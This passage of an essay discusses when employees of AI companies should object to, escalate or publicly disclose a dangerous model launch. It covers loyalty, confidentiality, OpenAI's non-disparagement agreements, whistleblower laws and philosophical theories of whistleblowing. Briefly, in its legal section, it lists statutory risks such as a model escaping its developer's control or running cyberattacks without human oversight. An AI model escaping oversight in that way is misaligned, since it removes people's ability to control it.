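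The resulting distortion can be very large. Suppose employees make 1,000 serious objections to launches and 300 succeed. If the press reports 2% of the successes and 20% of the failures, the public will learn of 6 successes and 140 failures. A careful reader of the news would conclude that objections work about 4% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. The failures people know about are also unrepresentative, because the best-known objectors are nearly always the ones who were right. Because Challenger broke apart, people remember the engineers who argued against launching it, but they have mostly forgotten the warnings that came before flights that landed safely.

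Collections of whistleblowing cases can mislead in the opposite direction. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and published 22. In the six that name the whistleblower, that person tried internal channels first and then went outside the company, and the company changed something. For example, Jack Poulson spent about a month asking questions inside Google about a censored search engine for China, then resigned and campaigned against it. Google eventually dropped the project. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft kept it on the market but updated some of its safety features.

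This evidence doesn't establish that going public always works or that internal objections never do. Someone whose manager fixes the problem in the first week doesn't become a whistleblower, so a list of whistleblowers will contain almost nobody who succeeded internally. The list may also miss people who went public and achieved nothing, because they attract less attention. AIWI didn't ask the companies for their side, and some of the changes might have happened anyway.

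An employee can often learn more by asking colleagues than from the public record. An evaluator's older colleagues can probably say when somebody last got a launch delayed, and how. If they can name three occasions in two years, the evaluator should ignore most of what the newspapers imply. If nobody can think of one, that is discouraging, but it is still worth asking whether anyone tried.

People who object and lose may also leave, which makes the next objection harder. Saunders writes that many or all of those who argued against releasing Critical models have since left OpenAI. Kahn and colleagues report that by October 2024, nearly half of the company's safety researchers had resigned within six months, and that some of the remaining staff looked forward to fewer arguments. So even an accurate success rate from two years ago may be out of date.

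### "It won't make any difference"

Suppose the evaluator has asked around and is fairly sure that the executive won't listen. Whether this removes the duty to object, on the grounds that nobody can have a duty to waste their time, depends on why the evaluator had that duty in the first place.

If the duty comes from preventing harm, futility weakens it, though less quickly than discouraged people tend to think. In the invented figures for the hospital launch, the harm was 1,000 units and the burden of objecting was 1. An evaluator who puts the danger at 4% should object if objecting has more than a 2.5% chance of working. If retaliation would add 20 units to the burden and happens 22% of the time, as in the 2011 survey, the expected burden rises to 5.4 units and the chance of success needed to justify objecting rises to 13.5%. At 82%, the rate among the named whistleblowers in fraud cases,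 the chance needed would be 43.5%. So an employee who is likely to face retaliation and unlikely to be heard may have no duty of this kind.

The chance of success also depends on what other people do. If the executive will delay the launch only when at least three of the six evaluators object, one evaluator's objection changes the decision only when exactly two of the other five also object. The chance of that is about 2% if each of the five has a 5% chance of objecting, and about 31% if each has a 30% chance. All six could believe that objecting is useless, and each could be right only because the other five believe it too. An evaluator who suspects this should talk to two colleagues before giving up, and the three of them could sign one email.

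A subtler version of the argument treats influence as something to save. One of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees said, "We have to be careful about the battles we choose to fight." Suppose that objecting now has a 5% chance of working, but will annoy the executive and reduce the evaluator's chance of stopping a launch next year from 30% to 20%. If next year's launch is twice as dangerous as this one, the expected loss from objecting now is four times the expected gain, so judged by results alone, the evaluator should keep quiet. People with very little influence sometimes have to choose which launches to oppose. But there will be another launch after next year's, and somebody who always saves their influence for a more important occasion may leave the company without having used any. Objecting may also use up little influence if it only involves a short email with the test results.

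Whether an objection is likely to stop the launch matters much less if the duty to object comes from a duty to avoid complicity. An objection withdraws the approval that silence implied, even if the launch goes ahead, but it doesn't undo the objector's other contributions. The Amsterdam students who reported the experimenter after writing the message to their friends had still written it. Similarly, an evaluator who objects and then signs the approval is still contributing to the launch.

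An objection may be worth making even if it saves no patients, just as most people think it is worth something to refuse to lie in a fraud that will succeed anyway. Such an objection is sometimes vanity, made only so that the objector can feel clean. A person who cared only about their own innocence would be an unattractive colleague and probably an ineffective one. But the evaluator can care about both their own innocence and the patients, and can word the email to improve its chance of persuading the executive.

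The duty to keep decision-makers informed holds even when an objection is unlikely to change the decision, but for a different reason. Its purpose is to make sure the executive knows what the evaluator knows, and it is fulfilled once the executive understands the message, whatever the executive then does. An executive who intends to launch regardless still ought to know about the 3 bad runs, because they may affect what the company tells the hospitals, how closely it watches the filter, and how quickly it reacts when something goes wrong. The two OpenAI employees who wrote about monitoring informed their executives, so those executives can't now say they weren't told.

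But this duty ends once the executive has understood the warning, because repeating it adds no information. The evaluator has a duty to send a first email, probably a second if the first got no answer, and almost certainly not a fifth. If the executive won't read any of them, the person making the decision still doesn't know, and the evaluator has to escalate.

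## What do loyalty and confidentiality ask of the employee?

An evaluator who has escalated a warning and had no answer may consider telling someone outside the company. The evaluator may owe the company loyalty and has almost certainly promised to keep its secrets. Neither was much of a reason against writing to the executive, who works for the same company and is entitled to know what its tests found, but both matter much more when the warning would go to an outsider.

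### Loyalty to a company

The philosopher Ronald Duska denied that employees owe their companies any loyalty. As John Corvino (2002) explains in *Loyalty in business?*, Duska argued that people owe loyalty only where a relationship calls for "self-sacrifice without expectation of reward," and that working for a company is not such a relationship. According to Oxford University Press, Duska concluded that whistleblowers who know their company is harming society face no conflict of loyalties. They have to weigh what they owe society against what they owe themselves, since they can expect reprisals.

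Corvino thinks the phrase about self-sacrifice can be read in two ways, and that the argument fails on both. If it means expecting nothing in return, the first premise is false, because people can be loyal to friends, and someone who drives a friend to the airport at five in the morning usually expects a similar favor one day. If it means only that nobody keeps track of what they're owed, the second premise is false, because many jobs qualify. People often stay late to rescue a colleague's project without asking to be repaid. Corvino still agrees with Duska that loyalty doesn't conflict with a duty to blow the whistle.

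Hajdin (2005), in *Employee Loyalty*, rejected four versions of Duska's argument, including one based on companies' failure to return their employees' loyalty. But Hajdin still put the burden of proof on those who think employees should be loyal, and argued that companies with publicly traded shares can change so radically that most employees can owe them only a limited loyalty. AI companies can change just as much before they sell shares to the public. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the researcher Carroll Wainwright left OpenAI in June 2024 saying that his faith in its non-profit structure had "significantly waned." Someone who had been loyal to a non-profit could reasonably wonder what they owed to the business it controlled.

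In *Whistleblowing and employee loyalty*, Larmer (1992) argues that whistleblowing is "entirely compatible with employee loyalty." The usual argument for this view is that a loyal employee wants what is really good for the company, which includes behaving decently. Taking the car keys from a drunk friend is loyal even if he is furious, and stopping a company from endangering hospitals may be loyal in the same way.

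This works well for objecting inside the company but less well for disclosure. If the evaluator goes to a regulator and the company collapses, it is hard to argue that the evaluator acted for the company's sake. A woman who reports her brother for murder may be right to do so, but she does it for his victims. It seems more accurate to say that disclosure can be both disloyal and right.

How much loyalty the employee still owes depends on why they set it aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* describes loyalty as a disposition to stick with an association that one values for its own sake, even at some sacrifice. A company can forfeit that loyalty by behaving badly enough, or something more important can override it. An executive who is honestly mistaken about a filter hasn't forfeited loyalty, so an evaluator who goes over that executive's head should still try to do the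 company no more damage than necessary. An executive who hides the test results from hospitals has a much weaker claim to that care.

Loyalty also allows plenty of criticism. The encyclopedia entry uses the idea of a loyal opposition, which opposes what an organisation is doing but stays within limits compatible with the organisation's good. That describes most of what the evaluator has done so far. If loyalty requires anything more, it is that the employee should normally give the company a fair chance to fix the problem before telling outsiders.

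Duska's argument doesn't count against loyalty to colleagues, who are better candidates for it than a company is. The engineer who built the filter may have spent three weeks helping the evaluator test the model, and disclosure could lead to an investigation of that engineer. This is a good reason to show the safeguards team the numbers first and to leave names out of any report, but it doesn't justify letting patients come to harm to spare a friend some embarrassment.

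Many people at AI companies would say that their real loyalty is to the mission. Uys and Senekal (2008), in *Morality of principle versus morality of loyalty*, hold that one can be loyal only to people or groups, so on their account these employees are acting on principle. Whatever we call it, devotion to the mission could lead one evaluator to go to a regulator because she believes the company has betrayed its purpose, and another to keep quiet because he fears a scandal would help a worse company win.

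### Why keep a secret?

Employees can have reasons to keep secrets even if they feel no loyalty. They have promised to, the company owns the information, colleagues need to be able to speak freely, and some information is dangerous in itself. Usually these reasons all favour silence, so nobody has to tell them apart. But when the secret is that a launch endangers people outside the company, the reasons no longer all favour silence.

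The first argument for confidentiality is ownership. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is secret, and that the company makes reasonable efforts to protect. If the law protected every disclosure by an employee, a company could get a rival's model weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves) by hiring one engineer. Companies would then have less reason to pay for research. This is a strong argument for keeping weights and training methods secret, but a weak one for hiding a test result. The figure of 3 bad runs in 50 is worth hiding mainly because customers and hospitals would object if they knew, and a company has no right to profit from their ignorance. Tenants should be told that their balcony is about to fall, even if the landlord owns the surveyor's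 report that says so.

A company also has less claim to secrecy than a person does. Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits*, a textbook on professional ethics, bases the right to privacy on people's control over their own lives and finds no strong reason to think organisations have a right to secrets to the same degree.

Protecting candour is a better reason for confidentiality, and safety depends on candour too. If somebody publishes the notes of the launch meeting, the engineer who said "I'm not sure about the filter" may say nothing at the next one, and the next evaluator will have less information. But this mostly justifies keeping secret who said what. An employee can usually disclose a test result without repeating the discussion of it. The exception is when a remark is itself the evidence, as when an executive writes "don't let the hospitals find out." Publishing that message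 might discourage other executives from writing such things down, which would make investigations harder, but that doesn't justify keeping it secret.

Of these reasons, only the danger of the information can get stronger when outsiders are at risk. The three bad answers contain usable help with an attack on a hospital, so a newspaper that printed them would cause the harm the evaluator wants to prevent. This is a reason to withhold the answers, but not the fact that the model gave them. Attackers could still learn from that fact which model to try, so it is safer to tell an official who can keep it confidential than to tell a newspaper. The evaluator also has to choose carefully what to copy, because downloading the entire test folder to prove one point creates a second place from which attackers could steal it.

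### Does a promise to hide a danger bind?

An employee may also have promised to keep the company's secrets. Jeffrey Wigand, who ran research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, had signed such an agreement. In 1995 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the company had manipulated its tobacco to strengthen the effect of nicotine. CBS held the interview back for months, partly because its lawyers feared a lawsuit for inducing him to break the agreement. Few people believe that Wigand should have kept his word regardless of the harm to smokers. Sanders (2013), in *The Responsibility to Lie and the Obligation to Report*, describes the obligations that come with joining an organisation as "at least prima facie," which leaves room for other considerations to outweigh them. The more interesting disagreement is over whether a promise to conceal a serious danger has some moral force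 that is outweighed, or none at all.

There are two good arguments that a promise to keep a danger secret has no moral force. One is that people can't give themselves a duty to do wrong by promising to do it. A hired killer, for example, has no duty to commit the murder he was paid for. The other is that if patients have a claim to a warning, the evaluator and the company can't cancel that claim by signing a contract with each other.

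Both arguments fit an agreement to keep quiet about one particular danger. If the evaluator accepts $50,000 from the executive never to mention the 3 bad runs, the evaluator has a duty to return the money but no duty to keep quiet. The arguments fit less well with the confidentiality agreement the evaluator signed on the first day of the job. That agreement covered thousands of harmless facts and contained nothing about hospitals, and there was nothing wrong with signing it. One could reply that it has an unstated exception for serious dangers, which any reasonable employer would have accepted if asked. But some employers would have refused, and it is hard to read an exception into an agreement when one side would have rejected it.

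The view that such promises have no force is also hard to apply when the danger is uncertain. In the invented figures for the hospital launch, disclosing the results outside the company was better than doing nothing when the chance of harm was above 3%. Suppose that breaking a promise adds 10 units to the 15 that already count against disclosing. The threshold then rises to 5%, so the promise changes the decision only when the chance of harm is between 3% and 5%. At 2% the evaluator shouldn't disclose even without the promise, and at 20% the danger far outweighs the promise. This seems about right for an ordinary confidentiality agreement. On the view that promises to conceal danger have no force, somebody has to name the probability at which a binding promise stops binding, and any figure would look arbitrary.

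A promise of confidentiality that has been outweighed can still give the evaluator reason to reveal only what is necessary, to as few people as possible, and perhaps to feel some guilt afterwards. People who think the promise had no force can reach nearly the same result by saying that only the part about the danger was void, so the evaluator must still keep the customer list confidential. In practice, the two views differ mostly in borderline cases.

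### Lawyers and therapists

Lawyers and therapists have argued about this problem for much longer than AI evaluators have. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form, treat nearly everything a lawyer learns about a client's case as confidential. But Rule 1.6 lets a lawyer reveal what is necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm." The official comment gives the example of a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if people who drink the water face a present and substantial risk of becoming gravely ill and telling the authorities is necessary to reduce that risk.

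The rule uses the word "may," so it permits disclosure but doesn't require it. A lawyer who keeps quiet about the water doesn't violate it, though some states do require disclosure in certain cases.

Under Rule 1.13, which covers lawyers who work for organisations, the client is the organisation itself and not the people who run it. A company lawyer who knows that an executive is breaking the law in a way likely to seriously injure the company must normally take the matter higher, if necessary to the board. If the board fails to deal with a clear violation, the lawyer may reveal information outside the company, but only as far as necessary to prevent substantial injury to it. This is a useful model of loyalty because the lawyer owes loyalty to the company rather than the executive, and must escalate but may choose whether to disclose. It offers little to outsiders, however, because only injury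 to the company counts. Disclosure to protect the public, for example from contaminated drinking water, falls under Rule 1.6 instead.

Therapists in California have a stricter duty. Minnesota State's textbook describes the case that created it. In 1969 a graduate student at Berkeley told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The therapist told the police, who questioned the student and let him go. The student stopped seeing the therapist and murdered Tarasoff that autumn. Her family sued, and in 1974 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must warn the intended victim in such cases. Therapists objected that they are bad at predicting violence and would have to betray many harmless patients. In 1976 the court replaced the duty to warn with a duty to take reasonable care to protect the victim, which might mean warning her, calling the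 police or taking other steps.

The therapist in this case had already broken a confidence, but it hadn't helped, because the police couldn't or wouldn't act and nobody warned Tarasoff. An employee who discloses a danger to an office that can't act on it may likewise break a confidence without preventing the harm.

The textbook also gives a general test for professionals, under which breaking a confidence is not wrong when the threat is major, clear, credible and so close that there is no time for an alternative. The hospital launch is due on Friday, and the threat is major and fairly clear. But the test requires a probability "approaching certainty," and the evaluator's estimate is 4%, so by that standard the evaluator would have to stay silent.

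Evaluators have a weaker reason for secrecy than lawyers and therapists do. Clients and patients need to tell lawyers and therapists embarrassing things to get help, and will stop doing so if they can't trust them. A company pays its evaluators to find out whether its product will hurt people, and the company itself proposes to run the risk. If lawyers and therapists may speak to save a life, it is hard to see how a weaker reason for secrecy could always justify an evaluator's silence. An evaluator can therefore act on a lower probability of harm than a therapist could, though the professions' caution is still a reason not to act on a very low one.

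### Opinions are not secrets

These rules all concern information. An employee who says publicly that their company is moving too fast, without giving details, reveals only an opinion. The company doesn't own that opinion, no colleague shared it in confidence, and attackers can't use it. So most reasons for secrecy don't apply to this kind of public dissent, unless the employee has also promised not to criticise the company.

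Current employees have dissented in this way several times in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. They could make that request without disclosing anyone's test results. In September, the Anthropic researchers Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks dissented in the same way when they publicly supported Jacob Coxon.

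The line between opinions and secrets isn't perfectly sharp. People took notice of Hubinger's agreement because his job lets him see things they can't, so it was some evidence, but it didn't reveal what any particular test had found. "I think our safety testing is too rushed" is an opinion, while "I wouldn't let a hospital near the model we're releasing on Friday" is phrased as one but gives away the launch date and roughly what went wrong. A useful check is whether a well-informed stranger would learn a specific fact that the company had kept private.

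Loyalty may require some restraint even in voicing opinions. An employee who writes a newspaper column before raising a concern internally has skipped the people best placed to respond. Criticizing the company can also make it hard for a senior employee to keep doing the job. In an extreme case in 1985, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against Neil Fraser, a tax official whom the government had dismissed after he campaigned against its policies, including metric measurement. But *The Whistleblower Defence to Employment Dismissal* reports that the court made an exception to public servants' duty of loyalty where health, security or life is in danger. The same exception seems sensible for companies. Even if a company can fairly expect its staff not to campaign against its logo, it can't expect them to keep quiet about whether its products are safe.

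### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees for much more than secrecy. According to AIWI's account, the company asked them to sign an agreement never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on the company's governance and safety teams, resigned in April and refused to sign. In a LessWrong comment on 11 May, he confirmed that the equity had made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at between $1.7 million and $2 million.

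He said he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future." He also said he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. So he was prepared to keep OpenAI's secrets, but he would have given up a fortune to stay free to voice his opinions of the company.

On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreements also banned former employees from mentioning that the agreements existed. As a result, when a former employee praised OpenAI or said nothing, outsiders, including people deciding whether to work there, couldn't tell whether that person was happy with the company or had signed an agreement. More than 500 people may have signed, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites.

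OpenAI backed down the day after Piper's article, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to take equity back, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. OpenAI then released former employees from the non-disparagement terms. Only five have said publicly that they were released, though others may have had nothing they wanted to say.

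A promise made under this kind of pressure is weak. The company was threatening to take away something people had already earned, and offering nothing new in return. It would be hard to blame a former employee who had signed because they needed the money and later broke their word to warn the public about a danger.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous ways to report concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks. The last request went furthest because it covered confidential information as well as opinions, but the letter limited it to cases in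 which other processes had failed.

Ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal activity, but the signatories wrote that "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated." In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that the company's agreements illegally stopped people from talking to regulators. AIWI found no public record of any action on the complaint, but five senators wrote to Altman about it.

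Companies have met some of the letter's requests. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. AIWI found that no other major AI company had published its full policy by then, though Anthropic had committed to doing so. In its index of company practices, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its agreements can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google each scored 7, while Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies scored 0. AIWI also warned that OpenAI's promises not to retaliate may be voluntary, and that it is unclear how separate the company's investigators are from its lawyers and executives. OpenAI still counts leaks to the media as misconduct, so it hasn't granted the letter's boldest request.

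### The law in December 2026

A company's policy binds only that company, which can rewrite it. Several laws now offer employees more protection, though their coverage varies greatly. California's general rule is section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. In 2025 the state's AI safety law, SB 53, added section 1107.1, which applies to "frontier developers," the companies that train models with the most computing power. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* put that state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, into its final form.

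| Rule | Who can use it | For which disclosures | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | Suspected breaches of any law or regulation | Government, police, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a "catastrophic risk," and breaches of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
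| New York Labor Law 740 (in force) | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Suspected lawbreaking, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Anyone can report, but it adds no protection against retaliation | Critical safety incidents | A new state office |
| EU Whistleblower Directive (for the AI Act, since August 2026) | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, the authorities, and in some cases the public |
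| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Employees and former employees | Lawbreaking, substantial and specific dangers, and security weaknesses | Government officials or people inside the company |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (in force) | Anyone disclosing a trade secret | Secrets that bear on suspected lawbreaking | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence |
| OpenAI's policy | OpenAI staff | Safety concerns and suspected misconduct | The company, regulators or Congress |

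A serious danger can easily fall outside these rules, as the hospital launch shows. If the evaluator works in California, section 1102.5 helps only if the company is breaking a law, and releasing a model with a doubtful filter may not break one. SB 53 was meant to close this gap. But under section 1107 of the California Labor Code, a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

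The evaluator is worried about human attackers who use the model as a helper. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't cover a cyberattack that a person directs, however large. So although the evaluator is almost certainly a covered employee, SB 53 probably doesn't protect a report about the hospitals.

The employee has a way around this if the company has broken its own rules. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that promised to test its filters with the model and didn't may have broken the law. Any employee in California could then report it under section 1102.5. This gives companies an incentive to promise less. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had warned that protecting only reports of broken company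 policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. SB 53 limits this problem by prescribing what a framework must cover, but a company can still be vague about which tests it will run.

An evaluator in New York would be better protected, because the state's general labour law covers people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health. The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. Normally the employee must first try to tell the employer, which the evaluator has done. That law is also why the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The act's sponsor, Alex Bores, dropped the section because his office thought existing law covered most or all of it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

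The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act will let members of the public report critical safety incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office must review companies' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Only incidents that have already happened can be reported, so the evaluator would have nothing to report before Friday. Section 1424 of the New York General Business Law preserves people's other legal rights.

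The European rules are the broadest about who can speak and to whom. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An evaluator in Dublin could argue that launching with an untested filter breaches that duty. The directive lets people go straight to the authorities, and it also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It protects public disclosure if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is good reason to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. None of the American laws in the table gives comparable protection for a leak to the press.

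US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) defend the bill with an example much like the hospital launch. A company finds that its model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that employees think are easy to get around, and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold doubt that current law would protect an employee who told the government. The bill would protect that employee, and no contract could take the protection away. AIWI described the bill in 2026 as still moving through Congress, so employees would need to check that it has become law before relying on it.

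Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, nobody is liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law." This immunity doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 forbids a company to retaliate against a covered employee who reports such a danger, or to ban the report by contract, but the section containing these protections doesn't mention trade secrets. A court might well decide that a report the state protects can't be a wrongful disclosure. Until one does, an employee would be wise to talk to a lawyer before reporting, and to describe the danger without revealing the model's design. The immunity covers trade secrets shared with the lawyer only when the employee suspects lawbreaking.

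### What protection is worth

Even where these laws apply, they work slowly. SB 53 requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel, but they send updates to the person who used it monthly and share reports with their directors quarterly, which is little help when a launch is five days away. An employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim to protection if the company found out who they were.

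An employee who does sue has some advantages. Under SB 53, they only need to show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees. The state's own penalty is a much weaker deterrent. The Institute for Law & AI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 11 minutes.

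Protection of this kind reduces the harm that disclosure does to the person who makes it. Suppose the evaluator faces a 40% chance of retaliation that would do 20 units of harm, on top of the 15 units that disclosure does in the invented figures. The expected harm is then 23 units, and disclosure is worthwhile only if the danger is above 4.6%. If a good law cuts the chance of retaliation to 10%, the threshold falls to 3.4%. But even a perfect law couldn't bring it below 3%, because the colleagues and the hospitals would still bear the other 15 units.

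The law can protect a disclosure that is wrong. An evaluator who finds a breach of SB 53 can legally report it to the attorney general the same morning without telling anyone at work, but if the executive would have fixed it that afternoon, the evaluator has treated the executive rather badly. The law can also fail to protect a disclosure that is right. If an evaluator in New York and one in San Francisco have the same evidence about the same model, they have the same reasons to worry about the patients. The one in San Francisco will probably face worse consequences for acting on them, which may excuse keeping quiet but doesn't reduce the risk to patients.

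## When may an employee take the matter outside, and when must they?

Suppose the evaluator wrote to the executive on Monday, and to the compliance team and the board on Wednesday. They have all read the warning, but nobody has tested the model and the filter together, and the launch is still due on Friday. According to the most widely taught account of whistleblowing, the evaluator may now tell someone outside the company, but doesn't necessarily have to.

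### Three conditions for permission, two more for duty

The business ethicist Richard De George developed this account in 1981, in an article about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Critics had asked why Ford's engineers never went public. De George thought engineers should warn their managers about such dangers, but that the public shouldn't have to rely on engineers being heroes. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the rule of thumb he proposed. Employees of a large corporation may go public about a product's safety if:

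1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
3. when their immediate superiors did nothing satisfactory, they exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

They have a duty to go public if, in addition:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong; and
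5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

Later versions relax the fifth condition. In the 1990 version, which *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)* summarises for students, a "reasonable chance of success" is enough. A version in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* requires the employee to have good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost. These differences can determine whether an employee has a duty to disclose. If the evaluator thinks disclosure has a 50% chance of working, that is a reasonable chance but hardly strong evidence, so the evaluator might have a duty under the 1990 version but not under the original.

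Critics object that the last two conditions require so much proof that they excuse too many people. A company controls most of the documents about its own products, so one that writes little down can leave its employees without the evidence that would give them a duty. And hardly anyone can have strong evidence of what a newspaper story will achieve before it runs. If two in five of the employees who know about a real danger had good documents, and one in five of those could show that disclosure would work, only 8 in 100 would have a duty to disclose.

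The first three conditions have the opposite fault, because they require no evidence. The employee has to be right that the product will do harm, but nobody can check that in advance. As written, the rule would let someone with only a strong hunch go to a newspaper once the board had heard them out and disagreed. A more sensible rule would require decent evidence even to permit disclosure, and more evidence when the employee plans to tell more people.

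### Complicity instead of rescue

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that De George's theory doesn't fit what we know about whistleblowers. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, lists the three mismatches, which Davis called the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure.

According to the blog Ethics Sage, the standard theory rests on a duty to prevent serious harm to others when we can do so with little sacrifice. The paradox of burden is that whistleblowers usually sacrifice a great deal by disclosing, so such a duty would hardly ever apply to them.

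The paradox of missing harm is that some whistleblowers reveal a wrong that won't injure anyone. Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly's testimony about Challenger. The crew were already dead, and although Boisjoly helped keep the official record honest, a false record is a harm only in a very loose sense. An honest record might save a later crew, but Boisjoly would have had good reason to tell the truth even if NASA had never planned to fly again.

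The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers often have little reason to expect success, and many fail. De George's theory implies that they had no duty to speak, which makes it hard to explain why so many felt they had one.

Davis therefore bases the duty on complicity. It applies to employees who belong to the organisation voluntarily and learned what they know through their work there. They must reveal it if they believe that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that their work "will contribute … to the wrong" (as quoted by CIO Wiki) unless they reveal it. Both beliefs must be justified and true. None of these conditions concerns the board, the chance of success or the harm to the employee.

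This makes the burden easier to explain, because people have to accept larger losses to stop doing wrong than to help a stranger. Someone who has accidentally poisoned a well must tell the village even if it means prison. A passer-by who noticed a strange smell from the well must also speak up, but few people would expect them to go to prison for it.

Kline thinks that the paradoxes rest on misreadings of De George's view and of cases such as Challenger and the Pinto. Kline mainly objects that Davis can't explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though disclosure can damage a company's reputation and cause its workers to lose their jobs. The public presumably wants protection from dangerous products and gains little from an engineer's clear conscience. This explains the laws well, but legislators can have different reasons for protecting whistleblowers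 than employees have for coming forward. Similarly, courts protect witnesses because trials need testimony, but a witness may testify because the robbers used his van to get away.

A more damaging objection is that Davis's theory leaves out people who know about a danger but have no part in it. The researcher would have no duty to disclose, even with perfect evidence and while already talking to a regulator. CIO Wiki adds that, on Davis's account, nobody can blow the whistle on a firm after leaving it. An evaluator who resigned would then be unable to do what might have been a duty the day before.

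*Silence as complicity and action as silence* offers a way to include some of these people. In its example, someone who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing students owes it to others to report the colleague, and becomes complicit by failing to. If the researcher owes colleagues the same kind of honesty, silence could make the researcher complicit too. But this is mainly a reason to tell the executive, who already knows.

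A simpler view is that there are two duties. Anyone who knows about a serious danger should prevent it if they can do so with a moderate sacrifice, and someone whose own work contributes to the danger should accept a greater sacrifice.

### Other accounts of the duty

Sissela Bok focused more on what whistleblowers do to other people. In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980) and related essays, she identified three elements of whistleblowing: dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation. In her view, whistleblowers should be accurate because they are dissenting from people who may know better, try internal channels first because going outside breaches loyalty, and be fair because they are accusing someone.

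De George's five conditions don't cover accusation, which is one of Bok's three elements. The evaluator could meet all five with a report that blamed the engineer who built the filter for the executive's decision. But none of Bok's elements concerns the whistleblower's own losses, so they are a better guide to how to disclose than to when someone must.

W. Michael Hoffman and Robert McNulty proposed in 2010 that the duty comes from human dignity. On their view, an employee with compelling evidence of serious illegal or unethical conduct that violates somebody's dignity has a duty to report it, first internally and then outside if the company does nothing. Exposing patients to a risk without telling them might count. The employee needn't expect to succeed, but is exempt if there are credible grounds to fear serious retaliation against themselves or others. The exemption is humane, but it means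 that fewer employees have a duty to expose a company the more harshly it treats whistleblowers.

Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola avoid this result by making reporting part of the job. As Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, they reason that people in an organisation depend on one another to perform their roles, so one person's wrongdoing threatens how the whole organisation works. On this view, an employee shouldn't have to be brave to make a report, any more than an accountant has to be brave to point out an error in the books. If employees suffer for reporting, that is a fault in the organisation.

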